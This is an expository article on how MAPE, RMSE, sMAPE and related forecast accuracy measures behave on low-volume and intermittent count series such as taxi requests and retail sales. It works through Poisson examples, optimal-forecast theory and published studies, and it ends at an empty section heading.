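# MAPE and RMSE on low-volume series, and the practice of excluding small values from forecast evaluations

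## What low-volume series are and how MAPE and RMSE are computed

An accuracy measure summarizes the differences between forecasts and observed values, often over many thousands of predictions, in a single number that people use to choose between forecasting methods. Two of the most common are the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which expresses each error relative to the observed value, and the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is in the units of the data and gives extra weight to large errors. Either is a reasonable choice for national electricity demand, where every value is far from zero. But much of what firms and cities forecast is low-volume, such as taxi requests in a suburb at four in the morning, sales of one brand of soup in one shop, or orders for a spare part. Most observed values in these series are zero or small, and one method can be much better than another by MAPE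 but much worse by RMSE. Some evaluators therefore exclude the small values.

### Requests per region per half-hour

*Deep Multi-View Spatial-Temporal Network for Taxi Demand Prediction* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical setting. It uses data from Didi Chuxing, a Chinese ride-hailing company, and divides Guangzhou into a 20 × 20 grid of squares, each 700 metres on a side. The task is to predict the number of taxi requests in each square in the next half-hour from the preceding half-hourly counts.

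The *actual*, y, is the observed count, and the *forecast*, f, is the prediction of it. A *sample* is one forecast and its actual, for one region in one half-hour. A *series* is one region's actuals in time order. Guangzhou therefore has 400 series, and a test week contains 400 × 48 × 7 = 134,400 samples if the evaluation keeps them all.

Didi's customers made about 300,000 requests a day in the data, an average of 15.6 per region per half-hour. The regions range from the business centre to the edge of the grid, and the half-hours from the evening rush to the middle of the night, so many samples could have an actual value of 0, 1 or 2 despite that average. A series whose actual values are typically that small is *low-volume*.

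The number of low-volume series depends partly on how finely the forecaster divides the data. *Spatio-temporal Prediction of Fine-Grained Origin-Destination Matrices with Applications in Ridesharing* (2025) examines hourly requests from one region to another and finds that sparse counts dominate when the cells are smaller. Dividing Guangzhou the same way would give 160,000 pairs of regions, so 300,000 requests a day would average 0.08 per pair per hour. Nearly every actual value would be zero, even though the city's total demand would be unchanged.

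Shops produce such data without any help from a grid. The M5 competition, a public forecasting contest, used daily sales of 3,049 Walmart products in ten American stores, or 30,490 series. About 60.1% of the daily values are zero, by the count in *Combining Probabilistic Forecasts of Intermittent Demand* (2023), and that count starts only at each item's first recorded sale. Spare parts are more extreme. *Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations* (2022) uses 5,000 monthly series of parts demand from Britain's Royal Air Force, each 84 months long, and sorts them by the average gap between one non-zero month and the next. In all 5,000 the gap exceeds 4/3 of a month, which means that roughly a quarter or more of the actuals are zero. The same test, with days for months, picks out 27,565 of the M5 series, or 90%. Forecasters call a series with many exact zeros *intermittent*. (The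 2022 paper uses the word more narrowly, and labels as "lumpy" those series whose non-zero amounts also vary a great deal.)

### The Poisson distribution

The simplest model of how small counts scatter is the Poisson distribution. Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts*, derive it for a supermarket. Suppose that N customers come in on a given day, where N is above a hundred, and that each of them buys a certain product with a small probability p, below 5%. They decide independently, and nobody takes two. The expected number sold is then λ = N × p, and the probability of selling exactly k items is very nearly

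P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

With 200 customers who each have a 1% chance of buying, λ is 2. The formula gives a 13.5% chance of selling none, and the exact value is 13.4%. The same reasoning applies to taxis, with people in a district as the customers and requests as the purchases.

The Poisson distribution has one parameter, λ, which is both its mean and its variance (the average squared distance from the mean), so its standard deviation is √λ. In a region with a mean of 100 requests, the actual count is usually within about ten of 100. In a region with a mean of 1, the actual count is 0 in 37% of half-hours, 1 in another 37%, 2 in 18%, and 3 or more in the remaining 8%. Even a forecaster who knew λ exactly could not tell which of these would come next. Series with smaller means have long runs of zeros. The textbook chapter *Error measures* plots Poisson series with means of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05,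 for which the formula gives 55%, 74% and 95% zeros.

Real counts mostly vary more than the Poisson distribution predicts. At Sainsbury's, a British supermarket chain, Tichy and colleagues report that customers buy 87.5% of items singly and 9.8% in pairs, which is a small departure from the model. The model fails for bathroom tiles, because a hardware store sells none of a given kind on most days and then a large number to one person redoing a bathroom. It would also fail for taxi requests when a crowd leaves a concert. In addition, no one knows λ exactly, and this uncertainty widens the spread further. For groceries, the Poisson distribution is therefore a rough limit on how precise a forecast can be.

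### Three measures on five samples

As an example, two forecasting models, A and B, predict five samples with actual values of 0, 2, 5, 40 and 200. The samples could be five regions of a city in the same half-hour.

| Actual | Forecast A | Error of A | A, % of actual | Forecast B | Error of B | B, % of actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | undefined | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 100% | 2 | 0 | 0% |
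| 5 | 6 | 1 | 20% | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| 40 | 42 | 2 | 5% | 34 | 6 | 15% |
| 200 | 210 | 10 | 5% | 180 | 20 | 10% |

The errors in the table are absolute errors, |y − f|, without regard to sign. Their average over n samples is the *mean absolute error*:

MAE = (1/n) × Σ |y − f|

Model A has an MAE of 16/5 = 3.2 requests, and model B has one of 27/5 = 5.4.

RMSE squares each error, averages the squares, and takes the square root of the result, which brings it back to the units of the data:

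RMSE = √( (1/n) × Σ (y − f)² )

The squared errors for A are 1, 4, 1, 4 and 100, which average 22, so the RMSE is 4.69. The squared errors for B are 0, 0, 1, 36 and 400, which average 87.4, so the RMSE is 9.35. RMSE is never below MAE on the same samples, and the two are equal only when all the absolute errors are the same size.

MAPE divides each absolute error by its actual before averaging. The ratio for one sample is the absolute percentage error, or APE:

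MAPE = (1/n) × Σ |y − f| / y

The first sample has no APE because its actual is zero. A common workaround is to skip such samples and average over the rest. *Error measures* finds this built into some forecasting software and criticises the practice. For the other four samples, A has a MAPE of (100 + 20 + 5 + 5)/4 = 32.5%, and B has a MAPE of (0 + 20 + 15 + 10)/4 = 11.25%.

A's RMSE is about half of B's, but its MAPE is nearly three times B's. Skipping the zero does not explain this disagreement, since A also has the lower RMSE on the four remaining samples.

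### Pooled scores and averages of scores

All these scores combine the five samples, regardless of region. A score computed over the samples of all series together is a *pooled score*. Yao and colleagues define both their MAPE and their RMSE this way. The alternative is to compute one score per series and then average the scores.

Averaging the MAEs of separate series gives the same result as pooling all their samples, as long as every series has the same number of samples, but the two methods can give different results for RMSE. If a forecast misses by 1 in every half-hour in one region and by 10 in every half-hour in another, the two regional RMSEs are 1 and 10, and their average is 5.5. The pooled RMSE is √50.5, or about 7.1, because pooling averages the squared errors across both regions before taking the square root.

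With MAPE, the gap between the pooled figure and the average of the regional figures arises because zero actuals are excluded. For example, a busy region might have 48 non-zero actuals in a day with an APE of 10% on each, while a quiet region has two with an APE of 60% on each. The pooled MAPE is 12%, since 48 of the 50 usable samples come from the busy region. The average of the two regional MAPEs is 35%.

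Neither figure is the correct one. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a pharmaceutical sales forecasting system, calls for both kinds of summary because an average over series describes a typical series, while a pooled score reflects total error against total volume. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) adds that the errors of different series can also be combined by a median or a geometric mean, and that one can summarise over time steps and over series in either order. Two published numbers labelled "MAPE" may therefore be different statistics.

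### How common each measure is

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) collects four surveys of forecasters in businesses and other organisations. The table gives the share of respondents for each type of error. Squared error covers both RMSE and the mean squared error (MSE), which is RMSE without the square root. The two always rank methods the same way on a given set of samples.

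| Survey published in | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 27% | 19% | 9% |
| 1995 | 10% | 25% | 52% |
| 2006 | 6% | 20% | 45% |
| 2007 | 9% | 36% | 44% |

The jump after 1982 probably overstates the change. The first row comes from *Evaluation of Extrapolative Forecasting Methods* (1982), for which Carbone and Armstrong asked people at a conference in Quebec City to write down the criteria that one *should* use. Of the 75 practitioners whose answers they kept, 20 wrote mean squared error, 14 mean absolute error and 7 MAPE. The group was small, the question was an open one about ideals, and Carbone and Armstrong wondered whether stated preferences matched real ones. In each of the three later surveys, though, percentage errors come first and squared errors last.

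Researchers, by contrast, used squared error more often than percentage error. In the 2008 volumes of the two main forecasting journals, Gneiting found 57 articles that summarised forecast performance by an average score. He counted 44 that used squared error, 23 that used absolute error and 13 that used absolute percentage error, with some articles using more than one. These figures are old, and they cover all kinds of forecasts, not only forecasts of counts.

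MAPE owes some of its standing to the first M-competition, in which Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues (1982), in *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods*, compared 24 forecasting methods on up to 1,001 series from firms, industries and nations. They reported five measures, including MAPE and MSE, after leaving out a few series with a MAPE above 1000%. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, describe MAPE as the competition's primary measure and say that most textbooks recommended it, but they disagree with the textbooks. Makridakis and colleagues also found that the methods' performance differed, "sometimes considerably", depending on the measure, so conflicting results like those for A and B are not limited to five invented samples.

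Both measures are still in common use. *Daily Emergency Call Volume Forecasting using Univariate and Multivariate TimeGPT* (2026) lists MAE, MAPE and RMSE among the standard metrics of its field, and *A Knowledge-Guided Cross-Modal Feature Fusion Model for Local Traffic Demand Prediction* (2025) uses the same three to evaluate its model. Some researchers have stopped using MAPE where zeros are frequent. *Accuracy-Preserving Stability Regularization for Large-Scale Retail Demand Forecasting* (2026) drops it for the M5 data because so many of the actual values are zero or close to zero. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), which tests Google's forecasting model TimesFM-3 against classical methods on simulated data, cannot report MAPE for its intermittent series because each contains a zero.

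## Why percentage errors become very large when the actual is small

Most of Model A's 32.5% MAPE in the five-sample example comes from one sample, where it forecast 4 requests for a region that had 2. Over the three busier regions alone, A's MAPE is 10% and B's is 15%, so a miss of two requests in one quiet region is enough to make A's overall MAPE higher than B's.

### Division by the actual

The same error has a larger APE when the actual, y, is smaller. A miss of 2 requests is 1% of an actual of 200, 5% of 40, 40% of 5 and 200% of 1. MAPE weights each absolute error by 1/y, so an error in a half-hour with one request counts as much as 200 errors of the same size in half-hours with 200 requests.

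When the actual is zero, the percentage error is unusable, because it is infinite if the forecast is wrong and undefined (0/0) if the forecast is also zero. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* gives an everyday example of a series with zeros, the monthly sales of a lubricant in large containers. In a study of many series, zeros can exclude a whole class of data from the comparison. The TimesFM-3 simulations in *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) include one intermittent process, in which each period has a 30% chance of demand, averaging 5 units when it occurs. The researchers generated 800 such series and scored forecasts of the last 12 periods of each. MAPE was undefined for all 800, which was almost certain in advance because the chance of 12 non-zero periods in a row is 0.3^12, or about one in 1.9 million. MAPE was defined for every series of the other eight processes, but the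 researchers had adjusted two of those processes beforehand to keep their values away from zero.

A nonzero count is at least 1, so dividing an error by it can't make the error larger, but measurements such as kilowatts can be arbitrarily close to zero. In *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026) look for the effect of small actual values in data on Seoul bicycle rentals and one household's electricity use. Their model has an MAE of 14.57 and a MAPE of 16.62% on the bicycle data, and an MAE of 0.0216 and a MAPE of 3.49% on the electricity data. They say periods of low demand inflate both percentages.

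That explanation is plausible, but these averages are not enough to establish it. An error of 14.57 bicycles is 16.62% of about 88. The MAPE would therefore be unremarkable if demand were always near 88, but badly inflated if demand were usually several hundred. Liu and colleagues do not give the average demand or say how they treated periods without rentals. The electricity figure of 3.49% is low by most standards.

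### Over-forecasts and under-forecasts

A sensible forecast of a count is never negative, so the worst possible under-forecast is zero, which has an APE of 100%. Over-forecasts have no such limit, as Tichy and colleagues point out. If the actual is 2, a forecast of 10 has an APE of 400%. A forecast that is ten times too low has an APE of 90%, while one that is ten times too high has an APE of 900%. MAPE therefore tends to favour methods that forecast low.

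*Measuring forecasting accuracy* (Davydenko and Fildes, 2013) describes a company where this mattered, a supplier of household and personal care products to European retailers. Its managers changed 4,779 of the 6,882 monthly sales forecasts that its software produced, and raised 71% of those they changed. The mean APE of the changed forecasts rose from 47.9% to 56.9%, but the median APE fell from 25.0% to 20.0%.

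The increase in MAPE came from the forecasts that managers had raised, where MAPE rose from 38.9% to 61.5%. The managers' largest errors tended to fall in months when sales turned out low, so MAPE divided large over-forecasts by small actuals. Davydenko and Fildes prefer a measure that compares absolute errors product by product, and by that measure the managers' changes reduced errors by about 10% on average. They do not recommend the median APE either, because it does not reflect how large the worst half of the errors are.

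They also tried leaving out every actual below 10, but many of the remaining errors were still larger than the actual, giving APEs above 100%. An APE is large when the actual is small compared with the error, which can happen even with an actual of 50 if the series swings widely.

The asymmetry matters much less where actuals stay far from zero. *Foundation or Formula?* attributes a change of ranking to it on a seasonal process with values around 100, but the result is not evidence of such an effect. By MAPE, the best method is a simple rule that repeats last year's value. By a scaled version of MAE, the best is an automatic statistical model, AutoARIMA, at three of the four series lengths tested. However, the MAPE figures combine all four lengths, and AutoARIMA did badly on the shortest series. Averaging the published scaled errors over the same four lengths puts all six methods in exactly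 the same order as MAPE does.

### The percentage errors of a perfect forecaster

Even a forecaster who knew the demand rate exactly would have large percentage errors on low-volume series. Suppose the number of requests in a region each half-hour follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, and the forecaster knows λ and always forecasts it. All the error is then due to chance. The table gives the expected APE over half-hours with at least one request and, for comparison, the expected absolute error over all half-hours as a percentage of λ.

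| Mean λ | Expected APE, non-zero actuals | Expected absolute error, % of λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% | 121% |
| 1 | 23% | 74% |
| 2 | 47% | 54% |
| 3 | 57% | 45% |
| 5 | 51% | 35% |
| 10 | 31% | 25% |
| 100 | 8% | 8% |

In the calculation for λ = 2, the forecast is always 2. Dividing the Poisson probability of each non-zero actual by 0.865, the probability of at least one request, gives that actual's share of the non-zero half-hours. Multiplying that share by the actual's APE gives its contribution to the total.

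| Actual | Share of non-zero half-hours | APE of a forecast of 2 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 100% | 31.3% |
| 2 | 31.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 20.9% | 33% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 10.4% | 50% | 5.2% |
| 5 | 4.2% | 60% | 2.5% |
| 6 or more | 1.9% | 67% or more | 1.3% |
| Total | 100% | | 47.3% |

Half-hours with a single request, when the forecast is one too high, contribute two thirds of the total. Half-hours with three requests, when the forecast is one too low, contribute less than a quarter as much, because they are somewhat rarer and their APE is only a third as large.

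The expected APE does not fall steadily as λ rises. It is only 23% at λ = 1, because 58% of the non-zero actuals are exactly 1 and match the forecast, and the only actual below the forecast is zero, which has no APE. From λ = 2, the forecast can exceed a non-zero actual. At λ = 3, an actual of 1 has an APE of 200% and makes up 16% of the non-zero half-hours. At λ = 10, the same actual has an APE of 900%, but it occurs only about once in 2,200 half-hours, and most actuals are fairly close to the forecast.

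The expected APE rises again as λ falls below 1, this time because the forecast is less than 1 and therefore too low for every nonzero actual. At a mean of 0.08, the hourly average for pairs of regions in Guangzhou, even a forecaster who knew the true mean would have an expected APE of 92%.

At λ = 2 and above, a forecast somewhat below λ, the true mean, would give a lower expected APE than these figures. Real data usually scatter more, so the figures are not typical of them.

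A high MAPE on low-volume data therefore does not necessarily mean that the model is poor. A score of 50% could come from an almost perfect forecast of a region with a mean of 2, or from a bad forecast of one with a mean of 100. Tichy and colleagues report that people in business tend to regard 5% as good, 20% as fair and 70% as unacceptable, whatever the volume. They argue that these judgements are meaningless unless the volume is known. They consider an absolute error of about 70% of mean sales excellent for a product that sells one unit a day, and 20% disappointing for one that sells 100. The last column of the first table is consistent with this, since the perfectly informed forecaster scores 74% at the lower volume and 8% at the higher.

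They use the term "naïve scaling trap" for the mistake of concluding from such differences that a model fails on slow-selling products. Ordinary MAPE can also mislead in the other direction. A region with a mean of 1 would have a MAPE of 23%, compared with 31% for a region with a mean of 10, so its forecast would look better even though the forecaster knows both means equally well.

### Ways of keeping the formula computable

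Many evaluations keep MAPE but change the formula so that it is defined when the actual is zero. The simplest change is to skip the zero actuals. A model could then forecast 50 requests for a region that had none without affecting its score. In the intermittent process of the TimesFM-3 study, skipping zeros would discard about 70% of the samples.

Another workaround is to add 1 to the denominator. Shen, Tziritas and Theodoropoulos (2022), in *A Baselined Gated Attention Recurrent Network for Request Prediction in Ridesharing*, do this for hourly taxi requests in New York, which they divide into 361 rectangles, and they still call the result MAPE. The change hardly matters when the actual is 200, but it halves the APE when the actual is 1. When the actual is 0, the percentage is the forecast times 100, so a forecast of 3 gives an error of 300%. Unlike ordinary MAPE, the score also depends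 on the unit, so counting soup by the case instead of by the can would change it.

A third change is to divide by the larger of y and a constant ε. *A Predict-then-Correct Loop Based on Few-Shot Continuous Contextual Bandit for Demand Forecasting* (2026) uses this formula and describes ε only as "a small positive constant". The size of ε matters a great deal if some actuals are zero. A forecast of 1 for an actual of 0 has an APE of 100% if ε is 1, and of 10,000% if ε is 0.01. In the second case, one such sample among 10,000 adds one percentage point to the MAPE.

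### Symmetric MAPE

The symmetric MAPE, or sMAPE, divides the error by the average of the actual and the forecast:

sMAPE = (1/n) × Σ 2|y − f| / (y + f)

*Lost in Serialization* (2025), a paper on language models, repeats an example that the forecaster Spyros Makridakis gave in 1993. If one value is 100 and the other is 150, symmetric APE is 40% whichever is the forecast. Ordinary APE is 50% if the forecast is 150 and the actual is 100, but 33% if the two are swapped.

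The symmetry holds only when the forecast and the actual are swapped. If the actual stays at 100, a forecast that is 50 too high gives an error of 40%, and one that is 50 too low gives an error of 67%. Goodwin and Lawton made this criticism in 1999, and Tichy and colleagues accept it.

Small values remain a problem for the symmetric MAPE. An actual of 0.1 and a forecast of 0.2 give 67%, although the error is only 0.1. If the actual is exactly zero, any positive forecast gives 200%, the maximum. Kolassa (2026), in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, lists this as a shortcoming because the score is the same whether the forecast was nearly right or very wrong. A forecast of zero for a positive actual also gives 200%. When both are zero, the formula is 0/0, as R-bloggers' *Errors on percentage errors* notes, so *Phorecaster365* requires an explicit convention for that case.

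A correct forecast of zero usually counts as an error of 0%, which gives exact zeros a large advantage over forecasts that are merely close to zero. If 70% of the actuals are zero, a model that always forecasts 0 has an sMAPE of 60%, because it is wrong only on the other 30%, at 200% each. A model that always forecasts 0.01 has an sMAPE of nearly 200%, although the two forecasts are the same for any practical purpose.

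Something similar probably explains the sMAPE results for the intermittent process in *Foundation or Formula?*. A rule that repeats the last observed value, which is often exactly zero, scores 84–87%. TimesFM-3 scores 192–199%, the worst of the six methods in the main comparison, although it has the lowest scaled absolute error at every series length. Its forecasts are mostly close to zero but apparently seldom exactly zero. The researchers conclude that sMAPE is uninformative for this process.

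Benziane, Lardeux and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction*, use a modified sMAPE for groceries and snacks, because they found the ordinary one unstable near zero. Their denominator is the larger of y + f + 0.1 and 0.6. But their actuals are whole numbers and they round their forecasts to whole numbers, so y + f is either 0 or at least 1. The floor of 0.6 therefore applies only when both are zero, and settles the 0/0 case as an error of 0%. A forecast of 1 for an actual of 0 still has nearly the maximum error. (As printed, the new denominator also omits the division by two, which would roughly halve every score.)

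### One set of forecasts under five formulas

The choice among these formulas can change which model ranks first. Suppose that a third model, C, forecasts 3 requests for the region that had none and is exactly right about the other four samples. C has the lowest RMSE, 1.34, compared with 4.69 for A and 9.35 for B.

| Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip zero actuals | 32.5% | 11.3% | 0% |
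| Divide by y + 1 | 38.6% | 8.3% | 60% |
| Divide by y, or by 1 if larger | 46% | 9% | 60% |
| Divide by y, or by 0.01 if larger | 2,026% | 9% | 6,000% |
| sMAPE, with 0/0 counted as 0 | 58.9% | 9.8% | 40% |

C ranks first if the evaluator skips zeros, second by sMAPE, and last if the evaluator adds 1 to the denominator. B's score changes little because B forecast the zero correctly and its other errors are on larger actuals.

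A paper could call any of the first four rows "MAPE". *Phorecaster365* calls for evaluators to report undefined denominators and the data they affect, instead of silently substituting a constant. For C, they would report the 0% and state that it covers only four of the five samples.

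## Which forecast each measure rewards

If half-hourly requests in a region follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2, a forecaster who always predicts 2 has an expected APE of 47% over the half-hours with at least one request. A forecaster who always predicts 1 has an expected APE of 42%, so choosing between them by MAPE means choosing the forecast that is half the true mean.

The *optimal forecast* under a measure is the number with the lowest expected score, given the probabilities of the possible actual values. A forecaster who knows all of those probabilities still has to choose one number, and the best choice depends on the measure.

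### Mean, median and reweighted median

Under squared error, the optimal forecast is the mean. If the possible actuals have mean μ, the expected squared error of a forecast f is

variance + (μ − f)²

The variance does not depend on the forecast, and the second term is zero when f = μ. RMSE has the same optimal forecast, because taking a square root does not change which forecast has the lowest score.

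The median, the value with half of the probability on either side, minimizes expected absolute error. If the forecaster raises the forecast by a small amount d, the absolute error grows by d when the actual value is at or below the old forecast and shrinks by d when it is higher. Raising the forecast therefore reduces the expected error as long as more than half of the probability lies above it.

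The same argument applies to APE, except that the error grows or shrinks by d/y instead of d. The optimal forecast is therefore the median of a reweighted distribution, in which each outcome's weight is proportional to its probability divided by y.

This is a case of a more general result, Theorem 2.7 in Gneiting's paper. Take any score S(f, y) and multiply it by a weight w(y) that depends only on the actual. The optimal forecast under the new score is the same kind of quantity as before (a mean if it was a mean, a median if it was a median), but for a distribution with the probabilities

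P_w(y) = w(y) × P(y) / W, where W = Σ w(k) × P(k)

The proof takes one line. The expected weighted score is

Σ P(y) × w(y) × S(f, y) = W × Σ P_w(y) × S(f, y)

and W does not depend on the forecast, so the same f minimises both sides. For MAPE, S is the absolute error and w(y) = 1/y, which gives the reweighted median. W must be finite, so the derivation fails if zero has a positive probability, unless the evaluator skips zeros and thereby gives them a weight of 0. (Leaving out all actuals below some threshold is also a weight of this kind.)

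The theorem also covers squared percentage error, which is squared error with weight w(y) = 1/y². Its optimal forecast is therefore the mean of a distribution that gives even more weight to small outcomes.

### A fair die

Stephan Kolassa and Roland Martin illustrated the effect in 2011 with a die, in an article that a blog post by the software company SAS summarises. The forecaster has to predict each roll with the same number. All six outcomes are equally likely and their mean is 3.5. Dividing each probability by the number rolled gives the reweighted distribution:

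| Roll | Probability / roll | Share of total | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| 2 | 0.083 | 20.4% | 61.2% |
| 3 | 0.056 | 13.6% | 74.8% |
| 4 | 0.042 | 10.2% | 85.0% |
| 5 | 0.033 | 8.2% | 93.2% |
| 6 | 0.028 | 6.8% | 100% |

The cumulative share passes one half at 2, so 2 is the optimal forecast under MAPE. *Error measures* gives expected scores of 52% for a forecast of 2, 61% for 3, 71% for 3.5 and 81% for 4. Even a forecast of 1, the lowest possible roll, has a lower expected error (59%) than the mean, 3.5.

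Variants of the percentage error have other optimal forecasts for the same die:

| Measure | Optimal forecast |
|---|---|
| Squared error, RMSE | 3.5 |
| MAE | any number from 3 to 4 |
| MAPE | 2 |
| Mean squared percentage error | 1.64 |
| sMAPE | 4 |
| Mean of absolute error / forecast | 5 |

Some companies divide the error by the forecast instead of the actual, because forecasts are less often zero. The forecast that minimizes this average error is too high, since a larger forecast also makes the denominator larger. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* finds that two large families of such measures can reward pessimism or optimism.

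### Poisson demand

The next table applies the same calculation to Poisson demand. The MAPE column covers only half-hours with at least one request, while the MAE column covers all half-hours. The optimal forecast under squared error is always λ.

| Mean λ | MAE-optimal | MAPE-optimal | MAPE-optimal relative to λ | Expected APE of λ | Expected APE of the MAPE-optimal forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
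| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | +900% | 90% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −50% | 47% | 42% |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | −33% | 57% | 45% |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | −20% | 51% | 44% |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | −10% | 31% | 29% |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | −1% | 8% | 8% |

At λ = 2, actuals of 1 make up 31% of the non-zero half-hours but 54% of the reweighted distribution, so its median is 1. In this row and every later one, the MAPE-optimal forecast is one request below the mean. One request is half of the mean demand in a region with a mean of 2 and 1% in a region with a mean of 100, so MAPE lowers the forecast most, relative to demand, at low volume.

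The constant gap is a property of the Poisson distribution. Weighting outcomes by 1/y lowers the centre of a distribution by roughly its variance divided by its mean, which is always 1 for a Poisson distribution. Real demand usually varies more. *Mean Absolute Percentage Error (MAPE) has served its duty and should now retire*, a blog post by Malte Tichy for the supply chain software company Blue Yonder, repeats the calculation with moderate extra variation. The MAPE-optimal forecast falls from 9 to 6 for a product that sells 10 a day, and from 99 to 72 for one that sells 100. MAPE can therefore favour forecasts well below the mean on high-volume series too, if demand varies widely.

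When a series has a mean below 1, MAPE rewards forecasts that are too high. Evaluators who skip zeros score only counts of 1 or more, so they never penalise a forecast of 1 for a half-hour without requests. Tichy imagines a supermarket that orders the MAPE-optimal quantity of each product every day. It sells an apple once in a hundred days but orders one daily, so the apples pile up. Dragon fruit sells 10 a day, but the supermarket orders 9 and runs short.

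### Forecasts of zero under MAE

MAE does not have MAPE's bias towards small actuals, but on sparse data its optimal forecast can be zero. This happens when zero has a probability above one half, because the optimal forecast under MAE is the median. For Poisson demand, the condition is met whenever the mean, λ, is below 0.69.

In a region with a mean of 0.3 requests per half-hour, a forecast of 0 has an expected absolute error of 0.30, while a forecast of 0.3, the true mean, has one of 0.44. RMSE is lower for the forecast of 0.3 (0.55) than for the forecast of 0 (0.62). A dispatcher with 100 such regions could expect 30 requests in the next half-hour, but the forecasts that minimize MAE add up to 0. In the M5 data, where about 60% of daily sales are zero, the constant forecast with the lowest pooled MAE is zero.

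Dividing MAE by a number that is the same for every forecast does not change which forecast it rewards. Kolassa (2016), in *Assessing predictive count data distributions*, points out that WAPE, the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of actuals, therefore rewards the same forecasts as MAE. He recommends squared error for point forecasts, or preferably a forecast of the whole distribution. In one of his examples, two demand distributions have the same mean, 0.4, and the same median, 0, but sales above 3 are about 34 times as likely in one as in the other. Neither the mean nor the median shows this difference, which matters to someone deciding how much spare stock to hold.

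Regional forecasts that are optimal under MAE or MAPE also generally do not add up to the optimal forecast for the total. If five independent regions each have a mean demand of 2, the MAPE-optimal forecast is 1 for each region, which adds up to 5. Their combined demand has a mean of 10 and a MAPE-optimal forecast of 9. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) shows the same problem with two series that follow a skewed continuous distribution with a mean of 2. The MAPE-optimal forecast is 0.69 for each series, but for their sum it is 2.67 if they are independent, 1.67 if they tend to rise and fall together, and 3.56 if one tends to rise when the other falls. The mean of the sum is 4 in all three cases. A company that requires its shop forecasts to add up to its national forecast therefore cannot, in general, have the lowest expected MAPE at both levels.

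### The statistician, the optimist and the pessimist

Gneiting simulates a volatile asset to show how misleading the usual comparisons can be. The asset's value each day is the square of a normally distributed number with mean zero and a variance that changes daily. Most values are small, a few are very large, and the long-run average is 1.

Three people forecast the next day's value. The statistician knows how the simulation works and forecasts the true mean for that day. The optimist always forecasts 5, and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05. Gneiting later adds a fourth forecaster, Mr. Bayes, who has the statistician's knowledge and also learns the measure in advance, so he issues the optimal forecast for it. The table gives average scores over 100,000 days. A MAPE of 1 means 100%.

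| Forecaster | Mean squared error | MAE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The pessimist has the best MAE of the original three and by far the best MAPE, despite using no information about the day in question. The optimist scores best if the evaluator divides each error by the forecast instead of the actual value.

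The pessimist narrowly beats the statistician on MAE because the statistician forecasts the mean, which is too high for this measure. The median on any day is only 0.455 times the mean. Mr. Bayes forecasts the median and clearly beats both.

The MAPE figures come almost entirely from a few days on which the value was extremely close to zero. On such a day the APE is approximately f/y, the forecast divided by the actual value, so the optimist, who forecasts 5, has a MAPE about 100 times that of the pessimist, who forecasts 0.05. The sizes of these averages mean little, because the expected APE of any fixed positive forecast is infinite here and the average would not converge in a longer simulation. A smaller forecast always does better in this case, so Mr. Bayes forecasts 0.0000000001 and gets an APE of 100% almost every day. The effect is less extreme for counts, because a forecast below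 1 is never optimal once the evaluator skips the zeros.

### Choosing between models by MAPE

*Are you sure you're precise?* (R-bloggers, 2019) argues that optimal forecasts matter when evaluating models as well as when fitting them, although forecasters sometimes regard them as relevant only to fitting. Someone who fits ten models by squared error and keeps the one with the lowest MAE has chosen the model whose forecasts come closest to the median. Choosing by the lowest MAPE favours the model closest to the reweighted median.

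Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, reports that choosing a method by MAPE systematically favors methods whose predictions are too low. He proposes using the logarithm of the ratio of forecast to actual value, so that a forecast of twice the actual value and a forecast of half the actual value have errors of the same size. In his simulations, where the scatter of the data grows in proportion to their size, this measure was far better than MAPE at selecting the right model.

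Measuring error by the squared logarithm of the ratio of forecast to actual still favors forecasts below the mean. Tofallis proves that a model fitted by minimizing this error predicts the geometric mean, which is below the ordinary mean whenever the outcomes vary. For rolls of a fair die, the geometric mean is 2.99, which is closer to the mean of 3.5 than MAPE's 2 but still too low. The logarithm is also undefined when the actual is zero, so the measure cannot be used directly on most low-volume counts.

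How much the choice of measure matters depends on the models being compared. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* describes a large empirical study that ranked forecasting methods by several measures and found only small discrepancies between the rankings. This is compatible with the theory. If the actuals scatter little around their mean, the optimal forecasts for the different measures are close together, and even when they are far apart, a better-informed model may rank first by every measure. The risk of a misleading ranking is greatest when the models are about equally well informed and one forecasts lower than the others.

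In an opinion piece in the journal *Foresight* (2025), supply chain director Patrick Bower calls it a myth that accuracy measures affect what people forecast. He suspects that few people in sales or marketing know how their company calculates accuracy. About 20 years earlier, he led a consulting team that analysed demand forecasts at several businesses. Every business's forecasts were too high, whatever measure it used, mainly because the sales and marketing staff believed in their own plans.

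Bower's experience fits that of the household products supplier whose managers raised 71% of the forecasts they changed. It is good evidence against the idea that planners secretly lower their forecasts to improve their MAPE. But Bower's argument does not apply to a program that tries 20 models and keeps the one with the lowest MAPE. Such a program will favour low forecasts without anyone intending it.

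### Whether any real cost has the shape of MAPE

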